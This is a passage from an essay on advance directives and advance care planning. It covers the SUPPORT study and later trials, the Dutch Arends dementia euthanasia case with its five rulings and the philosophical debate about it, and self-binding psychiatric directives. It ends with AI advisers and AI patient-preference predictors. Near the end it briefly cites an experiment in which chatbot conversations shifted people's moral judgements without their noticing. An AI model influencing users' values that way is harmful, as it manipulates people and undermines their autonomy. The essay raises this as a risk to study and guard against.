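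| Went beyond naming a proxy or a standard living will | 90 | 13% |
| Gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment | 36 | 5% |
| Refused such treatment in the patient's current condition | 22 | 3% |
| Patient's care was consistent with that refusal | 9 | 1% |

Calling this a 1% success rate would be unfair, because two-thirds of the documents were powers of attorney, which mainly name a person, and a standard living will could still have guided care once a patient was clearly dying. It is more worrying that care was consistent with only nine of the 22 refusals that applied. In two other cases, the patient may have changed their mind after talking to staff. With so few cases, the true rate of consistent care could be from about 20% to 65%.

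Recording more directives in medical records didn't solve the problem. A companion study, *Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Teno, Lynn and colleagues, 1997), found that records mentioned only 6% of patients' directives before a federal law required hospitals to ask about them. The figure rose to 35% under the law and to 78% with the SUPPORT nurse. But among patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation, 58% of those with a directive had a do-not-resuscitate order, hardly more than the 54% of those without one. (These figures are for patients treated after the law took effect but without the SUPPORT nurse.) Staff attempted resuscitation at 9% of deaths among patients with directives and 17% among the rest. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough that the study may have missed a real benefit.

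To check whether doctors knew about directives but ignored them, SUPPORT researchers reconstructed the care of 14 very ill patients who had reported having a directive and later lost some of their capacity to decide. They compared medical records, interviews and the nurse's account of each case. Directives played an important part in five cases and a limited one in seven. In the other two, a relative had wrongly said there was a directive.

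No doctor in these cases unilaterally overrode a patient's wishes. For most of the patients, the directive never seemed to apply because doctors and families didn't yet see them as "absolutely, hopelessly ill" (quoted from the study in Fagerlin and Schneider's *Enough*, 2004). Some directives were vague, and some relatives were absent or overwhelmed. Directives had more influence when a relative spoke up for the patient and discussed the prognosis openly with the doctor. The cases show how a directive can fail even when everybody means to respect it. However, fourteen cases can't show that doctors never ignore directives, especially when a research nurse was involved in all of them.

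### "No ventilator if terminal"

Suppose a woman of 78 has had slowly worsening heart failure for six years. Her living will says "no ventilator if I am terminally ill". She arrives in hospital with pneumonia, too breathless and confused to explain what she meant. Her doctors think a week on a ventilator would give her a 70% chance of recovering from the pneumonia. If she recovers, they think she would have a 60% chance of living another six months with her heart failure. Her overall chance of being alive in six months is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

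| What her words could mean | Does she refuse the ventilator? |
|---|---|
| She has an incurable illness that will eventually kill her | Yes |
| She will probably die within six months, counting the pneumonia | Yes (58% chance of death) |
| She will probably die of heart failure within six months | No (40% chance of death) |
| She is dying now, whatever doctors do | No |
| She doesn't want to depend on a machine permanently | No, if doctors will stop after a week |

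On the first reading, she has been refusing ventilators since her diagnosis, which she may not have intended. On the six-month readings, doctors can at least estimate her chances, but the estimate depends on whether they count the pneumonia. Heart failure is also very hard to predict, because patients often die suddenly. Fagerlin and Schneider cite research in which, on the day before death, the median patient with heart failure still had an estimated 50% chance of living six more months. So if "terminal" meant "more likely than not to die within six months", the clause would not apply to about half of these patients even the day before they died.

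*Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (Crane, Wittink and Doukas, 2005) describes a similar gap in a real case. A patient with advanced cancer had told her doctor that she didn't want resuscitation if her heart stopped. In hospital she developed a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, which her directive didn't mention. Her heart was still beating, so the hospital doctor felt obliged to put her on a ventilator. He had little on record about her values to help him judge whether she would have agreed.

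Doctors can take the woman with pneumonia off a ventilator if she doesn't improve, but they can't bring her back if she dies without one. A sensible response is a time-limited trial, in which doctors treat her for a set period and then reconsider. Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, recommend considering such trials when the prognosis is uncertain, and note that most ethical frameworks treat stopping life support as morally equivalent to not starting it. But if she dreaded being on a ventilator at all, even a week on one would wrong her. Routine use of such trials would also delay the effect of many living wills until treatment had failed, much as happened in SUPPORT.

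### Five conditions for a living will to work

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills have failed as public policy because they depend on a chain of five conditions. People must:

1. complete a living will;
2. know what treatment they would want;
3. state it clearly;
4. have the document reach whoever is deciding; and
5. have those people understand and follow it.

If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

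The first condition has probably become easier to meet, at least among people who are seriously ill. Fagerlin and Schneider estimated that roughly 18% of Americans had a living will. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (2023) reports that 40% of patients in an intensive-care study had completed a directive before they came to hospital, though some of these may only have named a proxy. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* (Alonso, Dörr and Szabo, 2017) reports that 42 of 143 patients who died on a German stroke unit had a written directive, according to their families. Many people also have reasons not to write one. In SUPPORT, 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision on resuscitation to their family and doctor.

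Later evidence, including the 2025 review that found that seriously ill people often change their preferences, supports Fagerlin and Schneider's doubts about the second condition. One of their examples is a study of 18 women in a natural-childbirth class. The women's preferences about anaesthesia were fairly stable before labour, shifted towards avoiding pain once active labour began, and moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia after the birth.

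To show how badly people meet the third condition, Schneider asked people what their living wills said. The usual answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Early forms were very general, so their designers wrote detailed questionnaires, but these asked about more than most patients could understand. The designers then tried "values histories", from which doctors were supposed to infer the answers. Fagerlin and Schneider think each improvement brought a new problem, and the small number of usable instructions in SUPPORT is evidence for their view.

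They consider the fourth condition the easiest to fix, though too expensive to fix everywhere. In one study they cite, hospital charts accurately recorded the directives of only 26% of the 182 patients who had one. SUPPORT's nurses did much better, but the decisions stayed about the same, as one would expect if other conditions were also unmet.

The evidence on the fifth condition is more mixed than Fagerlin and Schneider suggest. Reading a patient's directive did not help relatives predict her wishes in the 2001 trial, nor did it help the patient's regular doctor in a similar study. But it did help emergency doctors who had never met the patient. Written instructions may therefore be most useful to a reader who knows nothing else about the person, such as an AI assistant with a new user. Fagerlin and Schneider also count it as a failure that a quarter of patients in another study received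 care inconsistent with their living wills, though presumably three-quarters did not.

"Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" concludes that living wills cannot be fixed by revising them, and recommends powers of attorney instead. It makes an exception for patients with a clear medical condition, an imminent crisis, and strong, specific preferences. Its evidence is stronger on how living wills have performed than on whether they could be improved.

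### When care matched the document

A doctor who never sees a patient's refusal of a treatment may still withhold that treatment for medical reasons, so a missed refusal doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong care. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (Silveira and colleagues, 2010) looked directly at the care people received, using a national survey in which proxies answered questions about 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who had died between 2000 and 2006. Of these people, 42.5% had needed decisions about treatment near the end of life. Of those, 70.3% lacked the capacity to decide, and 67.6% of the people who lacked capacity had a directive.

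The results are much more favourable than SUPPORT's. Of the people whose living wills asked for comfort care, 97.1% received it, and of those who asked for limited care, 83.2% did. People with living wills were also less likely to receive all possible care (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.33). At that ratio, if 15% of people without a living will received all possible care, about 5.5% of similar people with one would.

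But nearly everybody had asked for less treatment, so these high match rates have the same weakness as the popular answer in the stroke study. The best test is the ten people who asked for all possible care, of whom only five received it. Silveira and colleagues point out that these ten were still far more likely to receive it than people who hadn't asked, with an odds ratio of 22.6, though the confidence interval ran from 4.45 to 115. The proxies reported from memory, and some may have remembered the patient's wishes as closer than they were to the care the proxies had chosen. People who write living wills may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

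The two sets of findings are compatible. Silveira and colleagues studied people who had died and compared broad categories of care, while SUPPORT included many patients who might still recover. "Comfort care" is fairly easy to follow once everyone agrees that the patient is dying, but it is much harder to decide whether a refusal of treatment applies to someone with a treatable pneumonia.

### Trials of advance care planning

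Randomised trials can separate the effect of planning from existing differences between people who plan and people who don't. Most of the recent trials test advance care planning, a broader process in which people discuss their values, choose a proxy and record their wishes. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) lists five large trials.

| Participants | What the trial tested | Size |
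|---|---|---|
| Patients with advanced cancer | A planning programme in six countries | 1,117 patients, 23 hospitals |
| Nursing-home residents | Planning videos | 12,479 residents, 360 homes |
| Older adults in primary care | Nurse-led planning | 759 patients, 8 practices |
| Adults with serious illness | Default options in directives | 515 patients, 20 clinics |
| Patients with heart failure | A formal planning programme | 282 patients, 2 centres |

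None found a meaningful difference in patients' use of health care, quality of life or whether their care fitted their goals. Morrison and colleagues also cite a 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews, which found no evidence that planning influenced end-of-life decisions or made care more likely to fit patients' goals.

One of the five trials, the larger of the two experiments with pre-ticked boxes (515 patients), doesn't belong on the list. Patients in every group received a directive, so the trial can't show whether having one makes a difference.

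The others could have missed a benefit limited to patients who lost capacity. In Silveira and colleagues' survey, about 30% of the people who died had needed decisions they couldn't make themselves (0.425 × 0.703). Suppose planning raises the share of this group who receive the care they want from 70% to 80%, and makes no difference to anyone else. If the others also start at 70%, the overall share rises by only 3 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, a trial needs about

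n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.715 × 0.285 / 0.03² ≈ 3,600

deaths in each group, where p is the average share across the two. Only the nursing-home trial was anywhere near that size, and it randomised whole homes, which reduces its statistical power. The trials are therefore good evidence against large benefits for everyone who plans, but much weaker evidence against a moderate benefit for the minority whose directives take effect.

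Planning can make patients feel more certain. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, 92% of patients in the planning group had a directive at discharge, compared with 33% in the control group, and their average decisional conflict score was lower (13 compared with 36). But these scores were missing for 20 patients in the planning group and only a few in the control group. Fagerlin and Schneider would also object that feeling more certain doesn't benefit patients if nobody understands their wishes any better.

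Observational studies tend to favour planning. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* (2024) cites a review of 113 studies that linked planning to less aggressive treatment, fewer hospital stays and more use of hospices. People who want to avoid hospital may be more likely to plan, which would explain why the randomised trials have mostly not found these effects.

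### Preparing people to decide

Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, propose that planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with doctors when the time comes. They would treat a directive as only one piece of information. Their method has three steps: choosing a suitable surrogate, talking about the patient's values as her health changes, and agreeing on how much leeway the surrogate has.

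In the second step, doctors ask about experiences more than treatments. The woman with heart failure might describe a friend's last illness and say what she would have hoped for and feared in her friend's place. After a stay in hospital, her doctor would ask whether it had been worth it. In the third step, the doctor would ask whether her daughter may depart from her stated wishes if the doctors recommend something else, and which decisions, if any, her daughter must never change. An answer that nobody should ever put her on a ventilator, even for a day, would work like a standing limit. Otherwise, her daughter could agree to a week's treatment without feeling she had betrayed her mother.

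Leeway matters partly because some wishes turn out to be impossible. Sudore and Fried describe surrogates who felt guilty because they couldn't provide enough care for a patient to die at home. But the proposal relies heavily on surrogates, who predict patients' wishes poorly. The discussions of values may also lead to statements as vague as those on the forms. Sudore and Fried concede, for example, that a wish to "maintain dignity" rarely settles a treatment decision. They hadn't tested whether their three steps improve decisions, and left that to future research.

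### The dispute since 2021

Morrison and colleagues went further and questioned whether doctors should promote advance care planning at all. They list eight steps that must all succeed for planning to work, including that health systems commit the resources to provide the care patients want. They also think planning can do harm, because it takes money and attention from other care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals followed written directives instead of talking to patients or surrogates. They would still have patients choose a proxy early, but would put the rest of the effort into training clinicians and helping families with decisions as they arise.

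Others drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. James Tulsky, a palliative care physician, told a workshop that seeing patients face decisions about life support with little notice had made people more concerned about the need for planning (National Academies, *The Challenges and Opportunities of Advance Care Planning*, 2021). Advocates also argue that planning is necessary but not sufficient for good care. That would explain why planning alone achieves little in trials, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. SUPPORT combined planning with prognoses and a dedicated nurse, and still failed.

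Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling wrote a reply to Morrison and colleagues. When GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, brought together guests from both sides, the hosts were surprised by how much the guests agreed. Sudore and Morrison's group both want patients to choose a trusted surrogate and want to help the surrogate make decisions as they arise.

Some lawyers have already changed their practice. In *Doing Away with Dogmatic Medical Directives* (Colorado Lawyer, 2022), a lawyer explains that he used to give clients a 40-page plan and now gives them one page naming their health care agents. He wants the law to make directives purely advisory. Colorado's statutes currently say that doctors "shall comply" with them. Advisory directives would suit patients who want to give others leeway to override them, but not the 39% of dialysis patients who wanted to allow none.

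Researchers still disagree on how to read the evidence. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* (2024) proposes renaming the practice "Advance Care Preparation" and cites a review that found planning led to care matching patients' goals only in studies of people about to die. *Effectiveness of digital tools in promoting advance care planning* (2026), a plan for a new review, states that research has "consistently shown" that planning leads to better care and closer agreement with patients' wishes, but the large trials contradict this.

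Definitions of advance care planning now put more emphasis on conversation. In *Ambiguities About Discussing End of Life*, van der Steen, Van den Block and colleagues (2025) describe how experts from 33 countries defined planning in dementia as a process of communication that includes the family and continues with them. Sudore is a co-author, as is Ida Korfage, who led the cancer trial that found no benefit.

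Sviri and colleagues report that in 24 Canadian intensive care units, directives had little effect on how much life-sustaining treatment patients aged 80 or over received. They still recommend advance care planning, but alongside regular family meetings and reassessment as the patient's condition and wishes change.

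## When the earlier instruction and the later person disagree

Some patients who no longer understand their own directive still say and do things that seem to contradict it. In the best-documented case, Marinou Arends, a nursing-home doctor in The Hague, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease on 22 April 2016, based on the woman's written request.

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets six requirements. The two most important are that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, a written request has been able to replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. The requirements then apply *mutatis mutandis*, or with the necessary changes. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen,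 2022) describes how five bodies disagreed about what those changes were.

### What she wrote and what she said later

Wijsbek and Nys (2022) give the fullest account of the facts in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, where they call the woman Mrs Cornel, a pseudonym. Her mother had spent 12 years in a nursing home with dementia before she died, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious and no longer able to remain at home" with her husband. She definitely did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia.

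In January 2015 she replaced the first of these conditions with "when I deem the time is right". The new version ended with her trust that, once her quality of life was low enough, "at my request euthanasia will be performed" (translation from Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*). She had also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on the request even if, fully conscious, she would have changed her mind.

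The new wording is odd, because someone who can still choose the moment doesn't need a directive. Wijsbek and Nys plausibly attribute it to a rule her geriatrician had told her about. At the time, the Dutch medical association required patients to confirm their wish just before euthanasia. A few months before her death, the association helped publish a guide that allowed doctors to act without this confirmation.

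By the end of 2015 she often said at home that she wanted to die, but not now. When her family doctor explained euthanasia to her, she thought it was going too far. When she was reminded that she might have to enter a nursing home, she answered, "All right, maybe then."

She moved into the nursing home in March 2016. She was calm most mornings but otherwise mainly anxious, angry and desperate, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check every reported case, when someone raised the subject of dying, she several times replied, "Not now though, it's not that bad yet."

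Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors, the treatment team and the family, who all agreed to go ahead. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. Mrs Cornel sat up as Arends injected the main drug, and her family held her while Arends gave the rest. Arends first reported the movement as physical resistance and later described it as a reflex, which an anaesthetist supported.

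### Five rulings

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | Arends had not met the requirements for a clear request and for careful performance |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning |
| District court, September 2019 | Acquitted her of unlawful euthanasia and murder |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Upheld the acquittal and quashed the warning |

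This was the first criminal prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 law, and even the prosecutors asked the court not to punish her.

The review committee saw two ways to read the 2015 document. Mrs Cornel might have wanted it to replace her spoken request once she could no longer make one, or she might have expected to ask for euthanasia herself. Because death is irreversible, the committee thought Arends should have followed the second, narrower reading, under which Mrs Cornel never made the necessary request. It also held that Arends should have stopped when Mrs Cornel sat up, because someone who can't understand euthanasia may still be able to refuse a needle.

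The district court replied that the narrower reading would make the directive only an announcement that she might ask for something later. Her conversations with her doctors and family showed she had wanted more than that. The court also found no legal duty to ask a patient to confirm a wish she can no longer understand.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) agreed that doctors may interpret a written request in light of other evidence of what the patient intended. The request must specifically cover the situation in which advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. Even then, the doctor can't act unless the patient is suffering unbearably, and should normally consult two independent doctors instead of one. The court also accepted that a doctor may sedate a patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably.

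The court held that a patient's later words and behaviour can block euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described. If she had written that nursing-home life would be unbearable but seemed content there, the doctor would presumably have to stop. But once she can no longer form a will about the matter, saying "no" doesn't automatically withdraw the request, because her words then count as evidence about her condition and not as a new decision.

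That distinction is coherent, but it relies on the doctor to decide which kind of "no" she is hearing. Arends told the regional disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said she didn't want to die. Buijsen points out that the phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will", read literally, describes only someone in a deep coma. He also faults the Supreme Court for relying on parliamentary papers from around 2000 without mentioning fundamental rights, such as the state's duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect vulnerable people. He thinks the court may have reached the right interpretation but didn't show that it had.

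The review committees have since changed their guidance to give doctors more room for interpretation (DutchNews.nl, 2020), but few doctors use it. According to *No (true) right to die*, six people with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a directive in 2022, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examines 14 requests based on directives, seven of which doctors carried out. In all of them, the doctors weighed the document against what the patient was expressing at the time, how much she seemed to suffer and what others thought. So even where the law lets a directive stand in for a request, doctors tend to treat it as one piece of evidence.

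### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

Ronald Dworkin's defence of following a person's earlier choice over their later wishes depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as enjoying music. Critical interests are interests in what one values becoming real, whether or not one experiences the result. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, others can still serve his interest in its preservation after he dies.

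Dworkin argues that a person's most important interests are those she defined for herself while autonomous. If she loses her autonomy, those interests remain hers although she can no longer understand them, and she can't replace them. Dworkin concludes that others should follow her earlier directive, even if she now seems happy. He accepts this result for Margo, a real woman with dementia whom a medical student remembered as one of the happiest people he had known.

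Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can change only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient as she is now. She also questions whether the patient is still the person who wrote the directive, since so little of that person's psychology may remain. If she isn't, the directive is an instruction about someone else's life.

Dworkin can answer the first objection with the sailor's boat, since others can satisfy some past interests in the present. Wijsbek and Nys answer the second by separating the person from the human being. They accept that Mrs Cornel was no longer the person she had been, and perhaps no longer a person in the full sense. But they argue that she was still the same human being, and that she had worried about this human being's future in 2012. Asscher and van de Vathorst add that the law has to assume this, because otherwise no advance directive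 could be valid.

Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, takes a position between the two. She points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values while leaving the ability to value intact. A woman with the disease may still care deeply about her daughter but no longer be able to arrange a visit from her. Jaworska thinks that woman's present values should govern, and that her surrogate should help her live by them.

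Dworkin's argument seems to favour Arends, because Mrs Cornel plainly had a critical interest in avoiding her mother's fate. But she may also have wanted to choose the moment herself and say goodbye, and she could do neither because she was sedated through her coffee before she died. By Dworkin's argument, doctors should serve her earlier values, but it doesn't establish which value came first when she couldn't have both, so it can't settle the dispute over what she meant.

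Mrs Cornel's present interests don't clearly count against the decision either. Medication had failed to relieve her distress, and the doctors and the review committee accepted that she was suffering unbearably. Dresser's own criticisms, in Miller, Dresser and Kim (2018), in *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight*, are mostly about the process. The directive was ambiguous, nobody independent had checked it when Mrs Cornel wrote it, and one doctor could decide alone whether deception and restraint were justified.

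Jaworska's approach depends on what Mrs Cornel still valued, which the courts hardly considered. She had been a teacher, and she gave the other residents tasks as if they were her pupils. She searched for her husband every night, and she was ashamed when staff found that she had soiled another resident's room. This suggests that she still valued her work, her marriage and her dignity, all of which nursing-home life frustrated. These values would have been a reason to look for ways to give her more time with her husband, but they don't clearly show that she had an interest in living on. "It's not that bad yet" also sounds like a value judgement, though Arends believed she no longer understood the word "euthanasia".

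Because she was suffering, her case doesn't require a choice between the three views, but Margo's would. Dutch law doesn't allow euthanasia for a contented patient, whatever she wrote earlier, but Asscher and van de Vathorst think doctors morally should follow her directive anyway. Wijsbek and Nys draw a more useful distinction. They argue that treating Margo against her earlier refusal would violate her autonomy, but declining to kill her wouldn't, because nobody has a right to have a doctor end their life. On this view, an earlier instruction has more authority when it forbids an action than when it demands one, which is a point in favour of standing limits.

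Critics of directives also argue that healthy people can't know what dementia will be like and might adapt to it, much as dialysis patients rate their lives higher than other people expect. Wijsbek and Nys reply that someone who adapts to a wheelchair reconsiders her values, whereas someone with severe dementia no longer can. They add that Mrs Cornel's prediction came true. But hers is a single case, and she had watched three relatives decline, so it is weak evidence that most people would predict as accurately.

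### Directives written from experience

The case for letting people bind themselves in advance is much stronger when they have already been in the state they are planning for and will come out of it again. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania and depression separated by periods of wellness. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) cites a median of one episode every two and a half to three years. During severe episodes, many people lose the capacity to decide about treatment and refuse help they would normally accept.

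A psychiatric advance directive records what someone wants in a mental health crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, as a special type in which people consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. The name "Ulysses contract" refers to the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

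The largest recent trial, reported in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), tested ordinary advance directives. It followed 394 French adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalized involuntarily in the past year. The researchers randomly offered half of them a form covering treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping, along with help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness and training to support others.

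| Over 12 months | Offered a peer worker (196) | Usual care (198) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 (14.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Had at least one compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |

The 13-point drop in compulsory admissions is large, with a confidence interval of 4 to 22 points. It means about one fewer person was compulsorily admitted for every eight offered the help. The share of people who went into hospital at all hardly differed. In the first group, 17 people (70 − 53) had only voluntary admissions, while nobody in the second group did. So most of the benefit seems to have come from people agreeing to go into hospital.

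The directives probably explain only part of the drop in compulsory admissions. At the usual-care rate, about 78 of the 196 people in the first group would have had a compulsory admission, 25 more than did. Yet staff followed a directive in a crisis for only 22 people, and it is unlikely that nearly every one of those directives prevented a compulsory admission. Talking to a peer worker may have helped people notice a relapse or ask for care sooner. The first group also reported somewhat fewer symptoms and felt more in control, though everyone knew which group they were in. The trial supports planning for a crisis, but it didn't test binding directives, because French psychiatric directives had no formal legal framework and nobody had to consent to force in advance.

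### Who wants to be bound

The best evidence on whether people want self-binding is a 2017 survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, recruited through the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Hindley and colleagues report that 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, but only 36% had ever told someone or written down what they wanted. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues found that 77% thought it a good idea for a plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, while 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

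These percentages are probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. The response rate was 5.6%, and people already interested in planning were more likely to answer. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea" and didn't mention compulsory treatment, so some who agreed may not have had it in mind.

Of the 463 people who explained their support for binding plans, 89% wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One gave staff permission to detain her if necessary and explained, "It gives back the power to me." But 26 of the 65 opponents who gave reasons said their thinking during an episode is valid. One person enjoyed mania, found it productive and feared that a psychiatrist would press for hospital treatment anyway. For that person, a binding plan would enforce the psychiatrist's values.

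People who distrusted healthcare professionals were also less likely to want both self-binding and a doctor's involvement (an odds ratio of 0.43). At that ratio, if 75% of those who trusted professionals were interested, about 56% of those who didn't would be. Trust presumably matters for AI assistants too, since a user who agrees to be bound has to trust the company that runs the assistant.

Of the 88 people whose plans had been used in a crisis, half felt that staff had highly or completely respected the plan, and 60% thought they had recovered faster. Only 23% found the plan very or extremely helpful in reducing overspending, perhaps because a document in a doctor's files can't stop someone from using a credit card.

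### What makes binding defensible

The bipolar case differs from Mrs Cornel's in four ways that matter for any binding preset.

| | Self-binding in bipolar disorder | Mrs Cornel's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience of the state | Earlier episodes | Her relatives' dementia, never her own |
| Recognisable trigger | Signs agreed with a clinician who knows her | Entering a nursing home, or a moment of her choosing |
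| Review date | Possible after every episode | One revision, then none once she lost capacity |
| Way out | She can cancel it when well | None |

Projection bias is much less of a worry when the person has been in the state before, because she is remembering it and not just imagining it. Tailoring the plan's trigger to her helps with the fear that others will enforce it too early. Hindley and colleagues describe a proposal in which the person, a clinician and her family or friends write down how to recognise that she in particular has lost capacity. Many respondents worried that their views might change without their updating the plan, and one opponent found the idea of being "committed to it forever" daunting. This is a reason to have the plan expire unless the person renews it.

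A way out can work slowly or require another person's agreement, so that someone in an episode can't immediately override the earlier instruction alone. Suppose a user with bipolar disorder knows that her manias begin with several nights of little sleep, followed by reckless spending. She could tell her assistant to hold any purchase above $500 for 48 hours whenever her watch records three such nights in a row, and to let her sister release the money sooner. A false alarm would delay a purchase by at most two days. She would review the rule every six months and could cancel it whenever she had been sleeping normally.

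An assistant following OpenAI's Model Spec would struggle to keep such a promise by default, because a later instruction from the user overrides an earlier one. She could cancel the rule at three in the morning with one sentence. That default is still right for nearly everyone. When the traveller who ticked "somewhat cautious" asks for the tight connection after all, she is a competent adult changing her mind, and the assistant should not hold her to the answer she gave in January. An assistant should hold users to an earlier instruction only if they explicitly asked it to, for a state they know they get into.

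### The user as she is and as she wants to be

A gentler conflict is when a user is competent but falls short of her own ideals. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers AI advisers that would help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model the user as she is, using interviews and perhaps her online behaviour, and would also model her aspirational self, the person she wants to become. If she asked whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host had cooked, it would suggest whatever seemed most likely to bring her closer to that aspirational self.

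Lang calls the difficulty with this design the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she values or aspires to now. If a woman who wanted to become vegetarian starts ordering steak, the first kind of adviser keeps nagging her even if she has sincerely changed her mind, while the second abandons her goal even if she only had a weak moment. As in the kidney experiments, behaviour alone doesn't show whether a person has lapsed or changed their mind. A user's aspiration may also be vague, unrealistic or contradictory, so the adviser might not know what to recommend even with a perfect record of it.

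Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". When what the user does doesn't match what she professes, the adviser points this out, asks whether she is giving in or reconsidering, and leaves the decision to her. The adviser resists sudden changes unless she has a strong reason, such as an experience that has transformed her outlook.

This is better than choosing either self in advance, but Lang thinks the adviser would have to be a competent partner in every area of philosophy. Lang hopes that taking part in the reasoning will protect users from having their values hijacked. The experiment in which short chatbot conversations shifted people's moral judgements without their noticing gives reason to doubt this, because an adviser that questions a user's lapses also has many chances to influence her ideals. It would be safer if she could read and edit the adviser's description of her aspirational self.

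Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, also want AI systems to put people's explicit long-term aspirations ahead of immediate desires they often regret. In the first of two studies of a nationally representative sample of American AI users, people mainly valued AI for practical purposes, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning. Social and emotional benefits were less common. In the second study, users who felt more able to shape a model's output also felt more in control and reported greater gains in what they could do.

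The second result is a correlation, and more capable users may just be better at getting what they want from a model. Neither study tested whether people are better off when an assistant holds them to their aspirations. In a trial, researchers could ask users to state a goal, randomly assign their assistants to follow either that goal or the users' latest requests, and ask the users months later which decisions they regret.

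## AI proxies for patients who can no longer decide

An AI adviser can ask its user about any gap it sees between what she does and what she says she values, but a proxy for an unconscious patient can't, and neither can the relative who usually decides for the patient. Relatives predict patients' wishes correctly only about 68% of the time, so researchers have proposed software that would advise relatives, or stand in for them when a patient has none.

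*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

A population model would predict S's choice from the choices of people like her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing this in 2014. They would survey a large sample about hypothetical treatments, record each person's age, gender, religion, education and so on, and fit a statistical model to the answers. If most young women of S's background said they would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that she would too. The model doesn't use her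 own opinions, so critics object that following its prediction wouldn't respect her autonomy even if it happened to be right.

Earp and his co-authors proposed a personalised predictor to meet that objection. Developers would fine-tune, or further train, a language model on S's emails, posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. They could give medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. The model might predict that S wanted feeding to continue even if most similar women wouldn't. It would also estimate how sure she was and how much she wanted her family involved.

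In the third design, the patient trains an agent while she is well and appoints it to speak for her. She can then correct its mistakes before anyone relies on it. No hospital had deployed an AI surrogate of any kind by October 2025, according to Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*

### Accuracy compared with relatives

The best direct comparison with relatives comes from Switzerland. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data on 1,811 older adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model on demographic data alone, another on information usually found in health records, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all three, including the demographic one, did better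 than the participants' own partners. But these were conventional machine-learning models, so the study doesn't show that a language model trained on someone's emails would do as well.

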